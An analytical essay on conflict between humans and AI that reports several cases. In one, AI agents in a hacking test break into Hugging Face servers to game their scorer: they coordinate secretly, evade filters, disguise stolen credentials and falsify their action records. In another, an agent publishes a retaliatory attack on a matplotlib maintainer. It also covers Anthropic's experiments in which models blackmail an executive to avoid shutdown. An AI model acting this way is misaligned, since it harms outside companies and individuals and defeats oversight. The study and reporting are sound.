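$IA$ is information asymmetry, which is how much the two sides differ in what they know about the conflict, each other and each other's intentions. $AT$ is how well the agent can work out a solution by analysis alone. Both run from 0 to 1. $RS$ is the agent's own sophistication divided by its estimate of the opponent's, so it equals 1 if the agent thinks they are evenly matched. The $\lambda$s are weights and $\theta$ is a threshold.

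Suppose all the weights and the threshold are 1. A Go program that treats its opponent as an equal might have an $IA$ of 0.1, an $AT$ of 0.9 and an $RS$ of 1. Then $IA - AT + RS$ is 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the program should just calculate. A negotiator facing a stranger with hidden priorities might have an $IA$ of 0.8, an $AT$ of 0.3 and an $RS$ of 1.2. The total is then 1.7, which is above the threshold, so it is worth asking what the stranger wants.

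The ring attack shows why information asymmetry has to cover more than the position on the board. Both players had full view of the stones, but only the attacker had information about the flaw. Examining the purpose of its opponent's strange moves would have helped KataGo, but its own estimates gave no sign that this was needed.

Chess at odds fits the formula less well. If Leela rates itself three times as sophisticated as its human opponent, the last term alone is 2, so by the formula Leela should model the opponent. But the term is just as large in an even game, which Leela can win without such a model. When Leela gives up a knight, the best move that analysis can find may no longer be good enough, and the formula has no term for that.

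Gurney has not yet tested the model in simulations or experiments, and does not specify the weights. Gurney also calls information asymmetry a necessary condition for theory of mind to be useful, but the formula only adds it to the other terms, so an agent could pass the threshold without any asymmetry. Gurney acknowledges this and leaves it to later research to decide whether asymmetry should be a requirement or an added term.

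### Where games stop helping

Outside games, no rules specify an opponent's aims in advance. The Go expert could lure KataGo because its goal was known. The engineers whose towns have lost power can't set a similar trap for the electricity system, because they don't know what it would count as a gain. Dennett suggests that on a distant planet, natural selection would give us reason to expect the inhabitants to pursue what helps them survive and propagate. An AI's training offers a similar but weaker clue, because the system may end up with aims its developers didn't intend.

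The maximin rule is also much less appealing when one party's gain isn't necessarily the other's loss. A pedestrian who followed it would plan for every driver to swerve at her, although hardly any driver has a reason to. To judge which bad outcomes are likely, she needs some idea of what drivers want.

The people who attacked KataGo also had advantages that they might not have against an AI outside a game. They could practise against a frozen copy for as long as they liked, and losing used up only computing time. Even so, Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these flaws before them, although many players and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. Another machine found the ring attack, after training that would have taken a single graphics processor about six years. Tseng and colleagues expect AI to be even harder to make robust in open-ended settings than in Go, so a more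 capable AI may well have flaws of this kind. But people might not find them in time, and an AI that kept learning might not lose to the same attack twice.

KataGo also had to keep to the rules. However badly the game was going, it could only place a stone, pass or resign on its turn. An AI in the world could copy itself to another computer or interfere with the people looking for its weaknesses. Those people could also cut its power, which the rules of Go don't allow.

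## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: attack and defence without known aims

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Unlike a Go program, which can act only within the game, they acted far outside the test they were taking. Hugging Face had to fend them off without knowing whose they were or what they were looking for.

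### From a test to a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an AI can break into software. Each agent has to exploit one particular flaw in a program and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the flaw in question, which makes those tasks unintentionally impossible.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to each other. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report.

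From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found it could leave messages for the others in a software store they all used. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined this message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, with reduced safeguards.

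According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from access to one server to administrator-level access in several parts of the network. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents set up the message board |
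| 10 July | Agents find working Hugging Face credentials online |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems, until Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert draws OpenAI's attention to unusual activity in its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible, and tells Hugging Face |
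| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |

OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected. It had also missed earlier signs. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were leaving each other messages, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

### What the agents were after

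Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym would score them. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. They held back because they believed the scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. So they looked for a way to fool the scorer, and hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked.

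The evidence is the agents' recorded reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Wijk and colleagues had an AI label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining, with as many labels per agent as applied:

| Motive in the recorded reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
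| Finding solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

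These numbers are rough. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and they think the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI that had taken part in the attack, assigned the labels. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it read, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them. Many agents also had no clear idea how the attack would help, and joined in the hope of finding something to share.

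However, the agents had little reason to disguise their motives in their reasoning. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small tests of this kind, but they showed no interest in altering the record of their reasoning. They seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't look there.

The agents' belief about the scorer was wrong. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Their elaborate model of what the examiners wanted led them to attack another company to get around a check that didn't exist.

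Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), later described the intrusion as an attempt to cheat by an agent that had inferred that Hugging Face might host the test's reference solutions. The agents were cheating, but most of them were probably looking less for solutions than for clues about the marking. Hugging Face could see what the agents had done but not their reasoning, and searching private datasets for solutions looks much like searching them for clues about the marking. Davidson's climber presents the same difficulty, because her choice of mountain doesn't reveal whether a belief or a desire lay behind it.

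### What each side knew of the other

By 16 July, Hugging Face knew a good deal about how its attacker worked, but not which AI model was behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous system that had carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. The company thought the model might be a commercial one whose restrictions someone had bypassed, or a freely available one that had none. Neither was right, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.

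In the same post, Hugging Face did not suggest an aim, and no published account records whether its staff had a theory about it while fighting the intrusion. They did assume some cunning, since they tried to separate real damage from "decoy activity". But Wijk and colleagues found little sign that the agents were trying to mislead people. Some of the apparent decoy activity may just have been hundreds of agents repeating each other's steps and failing.

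The agents knew they were in Hugging Face's systems without permission. One reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server, "not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue, noting that its task was impossible and that its peers were attacking anyway. At least one called the attack malicious and stayed out of it.

The agents gave little thought to the people at Hugging Face. There were exceptions. One agent wanted access to a dataset and chose, from several stolen accounts, one that looked well established, because a request from it was more likely to be approved. That choice required a rough idea of what the person reading the request would look for. But in a scan of all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a human to what was happening, and none did.

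The agents asked each other for help, passed on their notes before their time ran out, and in a few cases traded favours. They also put pressure on each other. One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own chances of passing, then tried to put it off. Another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose because it had already spoiled its chances by seeing the flag, and that the result could save hundreds of others. Arguing like that requires some knowledge of what the other agent is trying to achieve. None of the published reports describes an agent threatening anyone at Hugging Face or offering them anything, although an AI agent did put pressure on a person in the matplotlib dispute of February 2026.

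### Defence without a motive

Hugging Face's immediate defence seems to have suffered little from not knowing the agents' aim. The company closed the route by which they had entered, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and improved its alarms. These measures work against a spy, a thief or a machine cheating in an exam, so Hugging Face needed only to recognise the threat, as did the sperm whales that swam upwind. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly concludes that the attacker being an AI "doesn't change the fix".

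Hugging Face did report a difficulty over its own aims. When it gave the attack records to commercial AI models for analysis, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines, and reconstructed over 17,000 recorded events in hours. The company says this work would usually take days.

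Knowing the aim might have helped in other ways. An intruder that looks for records of an AI test probably comes from someone running one, so Hugging Face might have thought to ask the AI developers, and only OpenAI could switch the agents off. Hugging Face would also have known which datasets to protect first. But it would have had nothing to bargain with, since there is no sign that it held the information about the scorer the agents were looking for. OpenAI did, and if it had told the agents that nobody would check how they got their flags, they might have stopped targeting Hugging Face, though they would also have cheated successfully.

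The incident is a weak test of the defence because the attack had already lost most of its force by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents had stopped running at once, including every main coordinator that the investigators identified. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended them.

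### Hazard or threat

People who plan for disasters and attacks can distinguish hazards from threats by whether they adapt to a defence. A flood is a hazard because it doesn't adapt, so a five-metre wall will hold if the river rises to four metres. With a threat such as a burglar, who may try the windows after finding a new lock on the front door, the householder has to think about every way in, including the ones nobody has used yet.

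Much of what the agents did resembles the burglar's behaviour. When Hugging Face's filters rejected their connections, they looked for routes that the filters might let through. When a scanner refused an upload because it contained a stolen credential, an agent began disguising the credential. Others gave harmful files innocent descriptions. One agent may have considered keeping a method off the message board, in case a rush of agents using it led to a repair. If so, it would have been anticipating the defenders' response, but Wijk and colleagues aren't sure how to read the passage.

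But the agents were short-sighted. In the examples the investigators saw, the agents ignored security checks unless one blocked their next step, and then they worked around it. When Hugging Face cut off their access, one agent took the error message as a sign of maintenance or an overloaded server and decided to wait for the service to recover. Another told the board that its credential no longer worked. Neither seems to have considered that people had noticed them and shut them out.

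On this evidence, the agents were a threat. They changed their methods in response to defences, which doesn't require any idea of who put the defences there. They also adapted as a group. Once one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. A single agent that waits for a server to recover isn't very dangerous, but hundreds of agents that share every success will find most of the gaps a defender leaves open. We don't know how they would have responded to a determined human defence, because so few were still running when it came.

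### Goals that analysts don't expect

Investigators of a cyberattack usually infer a familiar goal from the intruder's actions, such as stealing money or state secrets. Less than three weeks before the intrusion, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, examined whether such methods could detect AI systems that had escaped human control. They drew on published research and interviews with 14 practitioners, and adapted a framework for profiling human attackers to a non-human one. They list a "goal and context problem" among the points where the analogy fails, because threat analysis assumes that analysts can work out an adversary's goals, and they may not be able to do so for an AI agent.

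They turn this difficulty into a possible warning sign they call "capability-goal mismatch", or "state-level sophistication applied to trivial objectives". The Hugging Face intrusion fits this very well, since hundreds of agents broke into a company's network over several days to pass a test. But an analyst can notice a mismatch only if they know the goal. On 16 July, Hugging Face could see that the attack was sophisticated but not that its goal was trivial, and what it saw was consistent with a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

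The study's other main sign, doing far more than a task requires, has a similar drawback, because an observer must know the task to recognize the excess. OpenAI knew the task and held the transcripts. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of the most revealing traces are privately held and want arrangements for sharing such data with independent monitors.

They also say that nobody had validated their framework against a real incident, because none had been confirmed. In the more dramatic of their two scenarios, an agent leaves its original environment and gathers resources on its own. They treated this scenario as the more distant one, and said it required abilities that AI systems had "not fully demonstrated". Within weeks, OpenAI's agents had left their test environment and were collecting credentials and computing resources from other companies.

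### An accident, or a conflict in the wide sense

In a blog post about Hugging Face's timeline, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls the intrusion an "accidental cyberattack". OpenAI describes its models' actions as an unintended byproduct of their attempts to solve the test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed that there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Fortune (2026) went further and reported that the AI didn't know it was hacking.

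The word "accident" is fair for OpenAI, which didn't want its agents to attack anyone. Its explanation reassured Hugging Face roughly as a believable apology reassures someone elbowed in a crowd. The word doesn't fit the agents as well, because they chose Hugging Face as their target and kept trying when its systems refused them. Their recorded reasoning, published about a month after Fortune's article, shows that they often knew they were doing something unintended and carried on. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot", which suggests it was more than a mishap.

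The case for calling it an accident rests largely on the absence of hostility. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts bear him out to some extent, since one agent that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines decided not to for ethical reasons, although it kept using stolen credentials. But hostility is the wrong test, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue in general terms:

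$$\text{catastrophic behaviour} \;\not\Rightarrow\; \text{malevolent intention}$$

The crossed arrow means "does not imply". A system that doesn't hate people could still resist their attempts to stop it, because continued operation and more resources may help it with its task. Sienicki and Sienicki add that not every capable AI has to behave this way. In July, the agents worked around whatever blocked them, and nothing in the published transcripts suggests that they were hostile to Hugging Face.

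In the wide sense, then, this was a conflict. The agents' pursuit of a passing score made it harder for Hugging Face to keep its systems secure, and Hugging Face's defences made it harder for the agents to get that score. It was not a conflict in the narrow sense, because Hugging Face didn't know the agents' aim. OpenAI had shut down the research model behind most of the attack by the time Hugging Face published its timeline in late July, so there was never a time when both sides knew what the conflict was about.

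The underlying aims of the two sides were not opposed, since a passing score on ExploitGym would not have harmed Hugging Face. The agents' aim clashed more directly with OpenAI's. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, and the agents were trying to make that measurement wrong, although they knew from their instructions that only the intended solution counted. OpenAI has since said that the agents' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", but during the attack it did not know that they were working against it.

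## The matplotlib dispute of February 2026: an AI agent that put pressure on a person

The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked around its defences and gave little thought to the people who ran its servers. Five months earlier, another AI agent, known as MJ Rathbun, had tried to get its way by putting pressure on a person, Scott Shambaugh. Shambaugh is an engineer and one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python.

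### A closed request

Shambaugh described the dispute in four blog posts. In the first, archived in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explained that people using coding agents had been flooding projects like his with poor contributions. Matplotlib therefore accepted new code only if a human who understood the change took part. MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, software released about two weeks earlier that lets people give an AI agent a personality and have it work across the internet with little supervision.

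The task the agent picked from matplotlib's public list was to replace one function with a faster one. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's own website, reports that the replacement was safe in three places and cut the operation's time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the agent's pull request without a technical review because the task was for human contributors.

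The agent then searched through Shambaugh's past contributions and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice. It linked to the post under the closed request and added, as Willison (2026) quotes it, "Judge the code, not the coder." In *Two Hours of War*, it called this a "counterattack" and said it would watch how he responded, consider appealing to the other maintainers if the "gatekeeping" continued, and document future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors.

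Shambaugh replied on the pull request that the agent should have asked for an explanation, and that whoever had deployed it was responsible for its conduct. The agent published an apology admitting that its response was "personal and unfair", but left the attack online. The apology is archived in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*.

Reports differ on when Shambaugh rejected the code. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* quotes the technology news site The Register as saying he did so on a Tuesday (10 February). Mossdorf, in *WTF*, an article for the German site heise online, dates it a day later. The agent's activity log, which Shambaugh analyses in The Shamblog's third post on the dispute, suggests that both may be right. The agent began a 59-hour stretch of work on Tuesday evening and published the attack eight hours later, early on Wednesday. By its own account, it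 had submitted the code only two hours before publishing. Shambaugh must therefore have closed the request that night, and whether it was still Tuesday probably depends on the time zone. The agent also dated its apology 11 February. Shambaugh's first post followed on 12 February, according to CoClaw, a website about OpenClaw.

### The operator's part

The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously around 17 February, six days after the attack. In a statement that The Shamblog's fourth post reproduces, the operator describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, check regularly for replies and blog often about its work. After that, most of the operator's messages were very short, such as "respond how you want". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared.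 One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but it appears among denials, so "did" is probably a slip for "did not". When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it to act more professionally.

The operator also released the agent's "soul document", the text file that sets out an OpenClaw agent's personality. The file calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it not to stand down when it is right and not to be an asshole. OpenClaw agents can edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared, so the agent may have written some of its own instructions.

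Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent attacked him without direction, a 20% chance that its operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. His best evidence against a human impostor is that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and produced long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them. But that doesn't rule out an operator who typed one sentence at the right moment. In an interview with the actuary Jim Weiss, Shambaugh concedes that somebody could have steered the agent part of the time (Weiss, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, 2026). A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt.

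The main evidence that the operator didn't direct the attack is the word of the operator, who is anonymous and has a reason to play down their role. Shambaugh's 75% is only a reasonable guess. He thinks it matters little to future victims whether the operator directed the attack, since harassment has become easy either way. But it affects what the case can teach about conflict with AI. If the operator dictated the attack, one person was using a new tool to put pressure on another, and the idea of what would hurt Shambaugh came from a human.

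### A wrong theory of the maintainer

In its posts, the agent attributed Shambaugh's decision to ego, insecurity and fear of competition, and said he was protecting his fiefdom. It had some evidence for this. He had rejected its 36% speedup, yet it had found at least seven performance improvements of his own in matplotlib, including a 25% speedup.

The theory was almost certainly wrong. In his second post, Shambaugh says that he found this improvement himself and spent longer describing and measuring it than he would have needed to make the change. He says he left it undone because the project sets aside easy tasks so that new programmers can learn how to contribute. His conduct supports this account, since he probably wouldn't have publicized the improvement if he had wanted to keep such work to himself. The maintainers later decided that the gain depended too much on the machine to be worth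 having, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

The agent could have learned the real reasons before it started, since the task was labeled "good first issue" and matplotlib publishes its AI policy. In its apology, the agent correctly listed them as the burden of reviewing code, the goals of the community, and trust. It probably took them from Shambaugh's reply on the request, which gave much the same reasons.

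Shambaugh offered several explanations for the agent's behavior. In his first post, he thought it wanted its code in matplotlib and was trying to shame him into accepting it. In his second, he suggested that it might have read the rejection as an attack on its identity and on its goal of being helpful. By March, he was telling Weiss that such systems take on a role and play it consistently, and that people on the internet who see themselves as outspoken programming geniuses lash out like this.

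These explanations give the agent different aims. If it wanted the code accepted, it attacked Shambaugh to get that, and would presumably have tried something else if the attack had failed. If it was playing an offended programmer, it may have attacked because such a character would, with no plan for what he should do next. Its list of next steps suggests that it cared about his response, but an offended programmer would also write a list like that. Shambaugh therefore knew what the agent was asking for, but couldn't be sure that getting it was the agent's aim.

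The dispute was a conflict in the wide sense as soon as Shambaugh closed the request, because the agent was trying to get its code accepted and he was keeping the task for beginners. It probably never became a conflict in the narrow sense, because the agent had stopped opposing Shambaugh by the time it could say what he was trying to achieve.

The agent was wrong about Shambaugh's motives, but its attack still put pressure on him, because his reputation mattered to him regardless of why he had closed the request. His impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where somebody had linked directly to its post. He spent hours that same day drafting a reply.

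His knowledge of the agent protected him to some extent. He told Weiss that he was never afraid, because he knew that no enraged person was behind the post. Someone who thought a human had written it might have worried that the author would show up in person.

### Brute force and coercion

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), a book about military strategy in the nuclear age, the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. Brute force means taking what one wants or destroying what is in the way. Coercion means threatening to hurt the other side unless it hands over what one wants. A burglar who breaks open a safe uses brute force and needs to know about safes. If he instead holds a gun to the owner's head until the owner opens it, he uses coercion and relies on the owner's wish to stay alive.

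The agent could have used the equivalent of brute force if it had been able to break into matplotlib's code and insert its change. It would not have needed to know what Shambaugh valued.

Coercion is more demanding because it works only if the victim complies. Schelling points out that the coercer has to know what the other side values and fears. The other side has to understand what it must do to avoid being hurt. It also has to believe that it will be hurt if it refuses and spared if it complies, since someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to obey.

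These conditions can be put in a simple formula. Let $h$ be how bad the threatened harm would be for the target and $c$ what it would cost the target to comply. Let $p_r$ be the probability of the harm if the target refuses, and $p_c$ the probability of the same harm if it complies, both as the target sees them. A target that weighs only these costs should give in if

$$c < (p_r - p_c)\,h$$

Say a gang demands $2,000 from a shopkeeper and threatens damage that would cost him $10,000. If he thinks there is an 80% chance the gang will do it if he refuses and a 10% chance if he pays, paying saves him an expected $7,000 in damage, so he is better off paying. If the gang is just as likely to wreck his shop when he pays, paying saves him nothing and he should keep his money. The formula also shows why a coercer has to know something about its target. If it threatens something the target doesn't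 care about, $h$ is zero and the threat fails however credible it is.

### Coercion or retaliation?

The matplotlib post meets the condition about knowing what the target values. The agent chose to attack Shambaugh's reputation and searched his record for something that would damage it. *Two Hours of War* includes "research is weaponizable" among its lessons. The agent didn't need to know much about Shambaugh in particular to choose his reputation, because most people dislike being called hypocrites in public.

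It also made an imprecise demand. "Judge the code, not the coder" could mean that Shambaugh should reopen this request, or that matplotlib should change its rules on AI, which he couldn't have done alone. He understood it as pressure to accept the code, so the case roughly meets the condition that the target must understand the demand.

The post does not meet the remaining condition, that the harm must depend on what the target does. The agent published it without warning, so Shambaugh had no chance to prevent it by giving in. Neither the agent's comment on the request nor *Two Hours of War* offers to take the post down if he gave in, and the agent noted with approval that it had created a "permanent public record". In the formula, $p_r$ and $p_c$ were both 1, so the attack gave him no reason to comply, however little he would have lost by complying.

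Even an offer to withdraw the post might not have been worth much, because the agent could no longer control the story by deleting a page. Within days, the news site Ars Technica had published an article on the dispute with quotations that AI had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, as the site later admitted.

The attack was therefore mainly retaliation, and Shambaugh called the case "retaliatory" when he spoke to Weiss. The agent's plan to go to the other maintainers if the gatekeeping continued was slightly coercive, since that harm would have depended on what Shambaugh did next. But the agent listed this among its own next steps and did not address it to him, and an appeal to colleagues is a mild threat.

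Retaliation can still influence people who watch it. CoClaw argues that after an attack like this, every maintainer who sets a boundary runs a little more risk. A volunteer on another project who is about to close an agent's request can still avoid a post about herself by leaving it open, so the harm to her depends on her choice. The agent may not have intended to influence onlookers, just as the Retaliators in Maynard Smith and Price's simulation kept Hawks from spreading without intending to. Nobody has shown that maintainers have become more lenient, and Shambaugh didn't reopen the request.

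### Threats to a fictional executive

Shambaugh also worried, in remarks quoted by PC Gamer, about what an AI with real dirt on him could have made him do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had explored that question in 2025 with experiments on what it called "agentic misalignment", in which AI agents harm the organisation they work for to protect themselves or their goals.

The best-known scenario takes place at a fictional company called Summit Bridge. An AI model oversees the company's email, and its task is to further the company's interests. It learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and that he is going to shut the model down that afternoon and replace it. Anthropic first tried this with Claude Sonnet 3.6, which operated a simulated computer, as Willison reported at the time. The model wrote to the executive that it would reveal the affair unless he cancelled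 the shutdown.

Unlike the post about Shambaugh, the model's threat to the executive was coercion in Schelling's sense. The model picked a secret the executive badly wanted to keep, told him exactly what to do, and promised silence if he did it, so the harm depended on his choice.

Anthropic then ran a text version of the scenario on models from several developers, in which the planned replacement also had different goals from the model's own. It reported these rates of blackmail:

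| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The law professor Peter Salib concluded in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025) that essentially every model tested was willing to attempt harmful acts such as blackmail and corporate espionage. According to The Decoder, the models still misbehaved when instructed to let ethical principles guide every decision. They mostly behaved safely when Anthropic removed both the threat to the model and the clash of goals, which suggests that the blackmail was a response to these and not merely to a compromising secret.

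The common objection is that the scenarios are artificial. When an earlier version of the test made news in May 2025, Fortune (2025) called it "fictional and highly contrived". Anthropic's researchers largely agreed, saying in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real deployments usually leave other options. A model that reads about a shutdown and an affair in the same inbox may also suspect a test. Anthropic checked this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said it believed the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. Suspicion of a test therefore doesn't explain the blackmail, and may even make it less likely. But a model's stated beliefs may not be what drives its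 behaviour, and the rates are still weak evidence of how often agents would threaten people in ordinary work.

The experiments also can't show whether such threats succeed, because the executive never had to decide anything. A real executive would have had to consider whether the AI would keep its promise and whether it might make another demand.

At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use. The matplotlib dispute happened eight months later. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on an agent that had put pressure on a real software maintainer.

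Anthropic first suspected that the blackmail arose because its later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, it now thinks the tendency was already there after the initial training on large amounts of text, which includes stories about evil AI, and that the later training failed to suppress it. That later training had focused on conversations, not on agents that use tools.

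This resembles Shambaugh's view that the agent was playing a part it had picked up from people on the internet. If both views are right, an AI can threaten someone effectively without working out much about that person. Unlike sperm whales, which had no comparable information about whalers, the AI was trained on many accounts of what people fear. It learned from them that a husband will want to hide an affair and that a volunteer will mind being called a bigot.

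### How much an adversary has to know

To coerce someone, an agent needs to understand only some of that person's aims. The agent knew that Shambaugh would want to protect his reputation, and it could have based a threat on that even if it was wrong about why he closed the request. If it had understood his reasons, it would also have had a better estimate of $c$, how much he would lose by giving in. Accepting the code would have meant breaking the project's rules and using up a task meant to teach a beginner. The agent could instead have asked whether matplotlib had other work it could do with its operator's help.

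An attacker that only wants to do harm doesn't have to make a demand that the target can understand, and if the harm is physical, it needs hardly any idea of what the target values. A magpie can peck a cyclist without any such idea. Deceiving an opponent often requires only knowing how the opponent reacts. People who poison fire ants know that the ants carry oily corn home, and the Go expert knew that KataGo would complete the ring.

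Unlike force and deception, coercion also requires some understanding from the target. The electricity system that darkens the towns might cause more blackouts because it has learned that engineers change its settings after one. But to threaten the engineers, it would have to tell them what it wanted and convince them that the lights would stay on if they agreed.

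## Bargaining with a more capable AI: what each side must know

If the system that leaves the towns without power could tell the engineers what it wanted, and they could reply, the two sides might end their dispute by dividing the electricity. Political scientists have long asked why opponents sometimes settle and sometimes fight. James Fearon's 1995 bargaining model of war is a standard starting point, and philosophers and lawyers have begun to apply it to humans and AI.

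### A prize and the cost of fighting for it

Suppose humans and an AI both want a prize worth 100. The winner of a war takes all of it, but fighting costs each side 10, win or lose. If $p$ is the AI's chance of winning, war is worth

$$\text{to the AI: } 100p - 10$$

$$\text{to humans: } 100(1-p) - 10$$

If both sides think the AI has an even chance of winning, each expects 40 from a war. This is its disagreement point, the amount it gets if they reach no bargain. The AI will accept anything above 40, and humans will let it have anything up to 60. Both prefer any split in that range to war because peace saves the 20 that war would use up. A stronger AI gets better terms, but a bargain is still possible. If both sides put its chance of winning at 0.8, it gets between 70 and 90.

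Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a version in which war destroys a share $d$ of the prize instead of taking a fixed amount from each side. The AI's share in a bargain then lies between $p(1-d)$ and $1-(1-p)(1-d)$. (The paper gives the upper limit as $(1-p)(1-d)$, but that is the share humans would expect from a war. The most they would give up to avoid one is the rest of the prize.) If the odds are even and war destroys a fifth of the prize, the limits are again 40 and 60.

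In this model each side knows that the other wants as much of the prize as it can get. That is a reasonable assumption about two states that claim the same province, but people may not know what an AI wants. Suppose the prize consists of farmland and data centres, each worth 50 to humans. To the AI, the farmland is worth nothing and the data centres are worth 100. It has a 0.7 chance of winning a war, from which it expects 60 after the costs of fighting. If humans assume that it values things as they do, they may offer it half of everything, which is worth only 50 to it, and it will refuse. If they know its aim, they can offer all the data centres and keep all the farmland, which gives the AI 100 and still leaves humans with 50. Knowing the AI's aims can therefore prevent a war, though in many cases a cruder offer would also have prevented it.

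### Which AIs could go to war with humans

Goldstein applies the model only to AI systems whose goals conflict with those of humans, who can anticipate what others will decide and plan accordingly (strategic reasoning), and who have roughly human-level power. The systems don't need a government, as long as they can coordinate well enough to fight on a large scale.

The strategic reasoning condition requires the AI to have some understanding of people, but none of the three conditions requires people to understand the AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face gave so little thought to the people there that they would barely meet the strategic reasoning condition.

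The condition about power excludes both weak systems, which pose little risk, and vastly stronger ones. Goldstein says that strategic models don't apply to people who step on anthills, because the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power grows. Such a case is also uninteresting within the model, which predicts peace on terms close to surrender. Suppose the stakes are worth 100, the AI's chance of winning is 0.99, and a war would cost it only 0.1. War is then worth 98.9 to the AI, which leaves humans at most 1.1. Humans would accept, because if a war still costs them 10, their expected payoff from fighting is −9.

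This result depends at least as much on the AI's small losses from fighting as on its strength. A much weaker party can still get tolerable terms if it can inflict large losses while being defeated. If war would lose the AI 30 even in victory, it would expect only 69 from fighting, and humans could keep up to 31 although they would almost certainly be defeated in a war.

### Disagreement about power

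Two sides may understand each other's aims perfectly and still disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.8, humans put it at 0.5, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, as before. The AI expects 70 from a war and refuses anything less. Humans expect 40, so they will yield at most 60. No bargain satisfies both. With these losses, no bargain is possible when the AI's estimate of its own chance exceeds the humans' estimate by more than 0.2.

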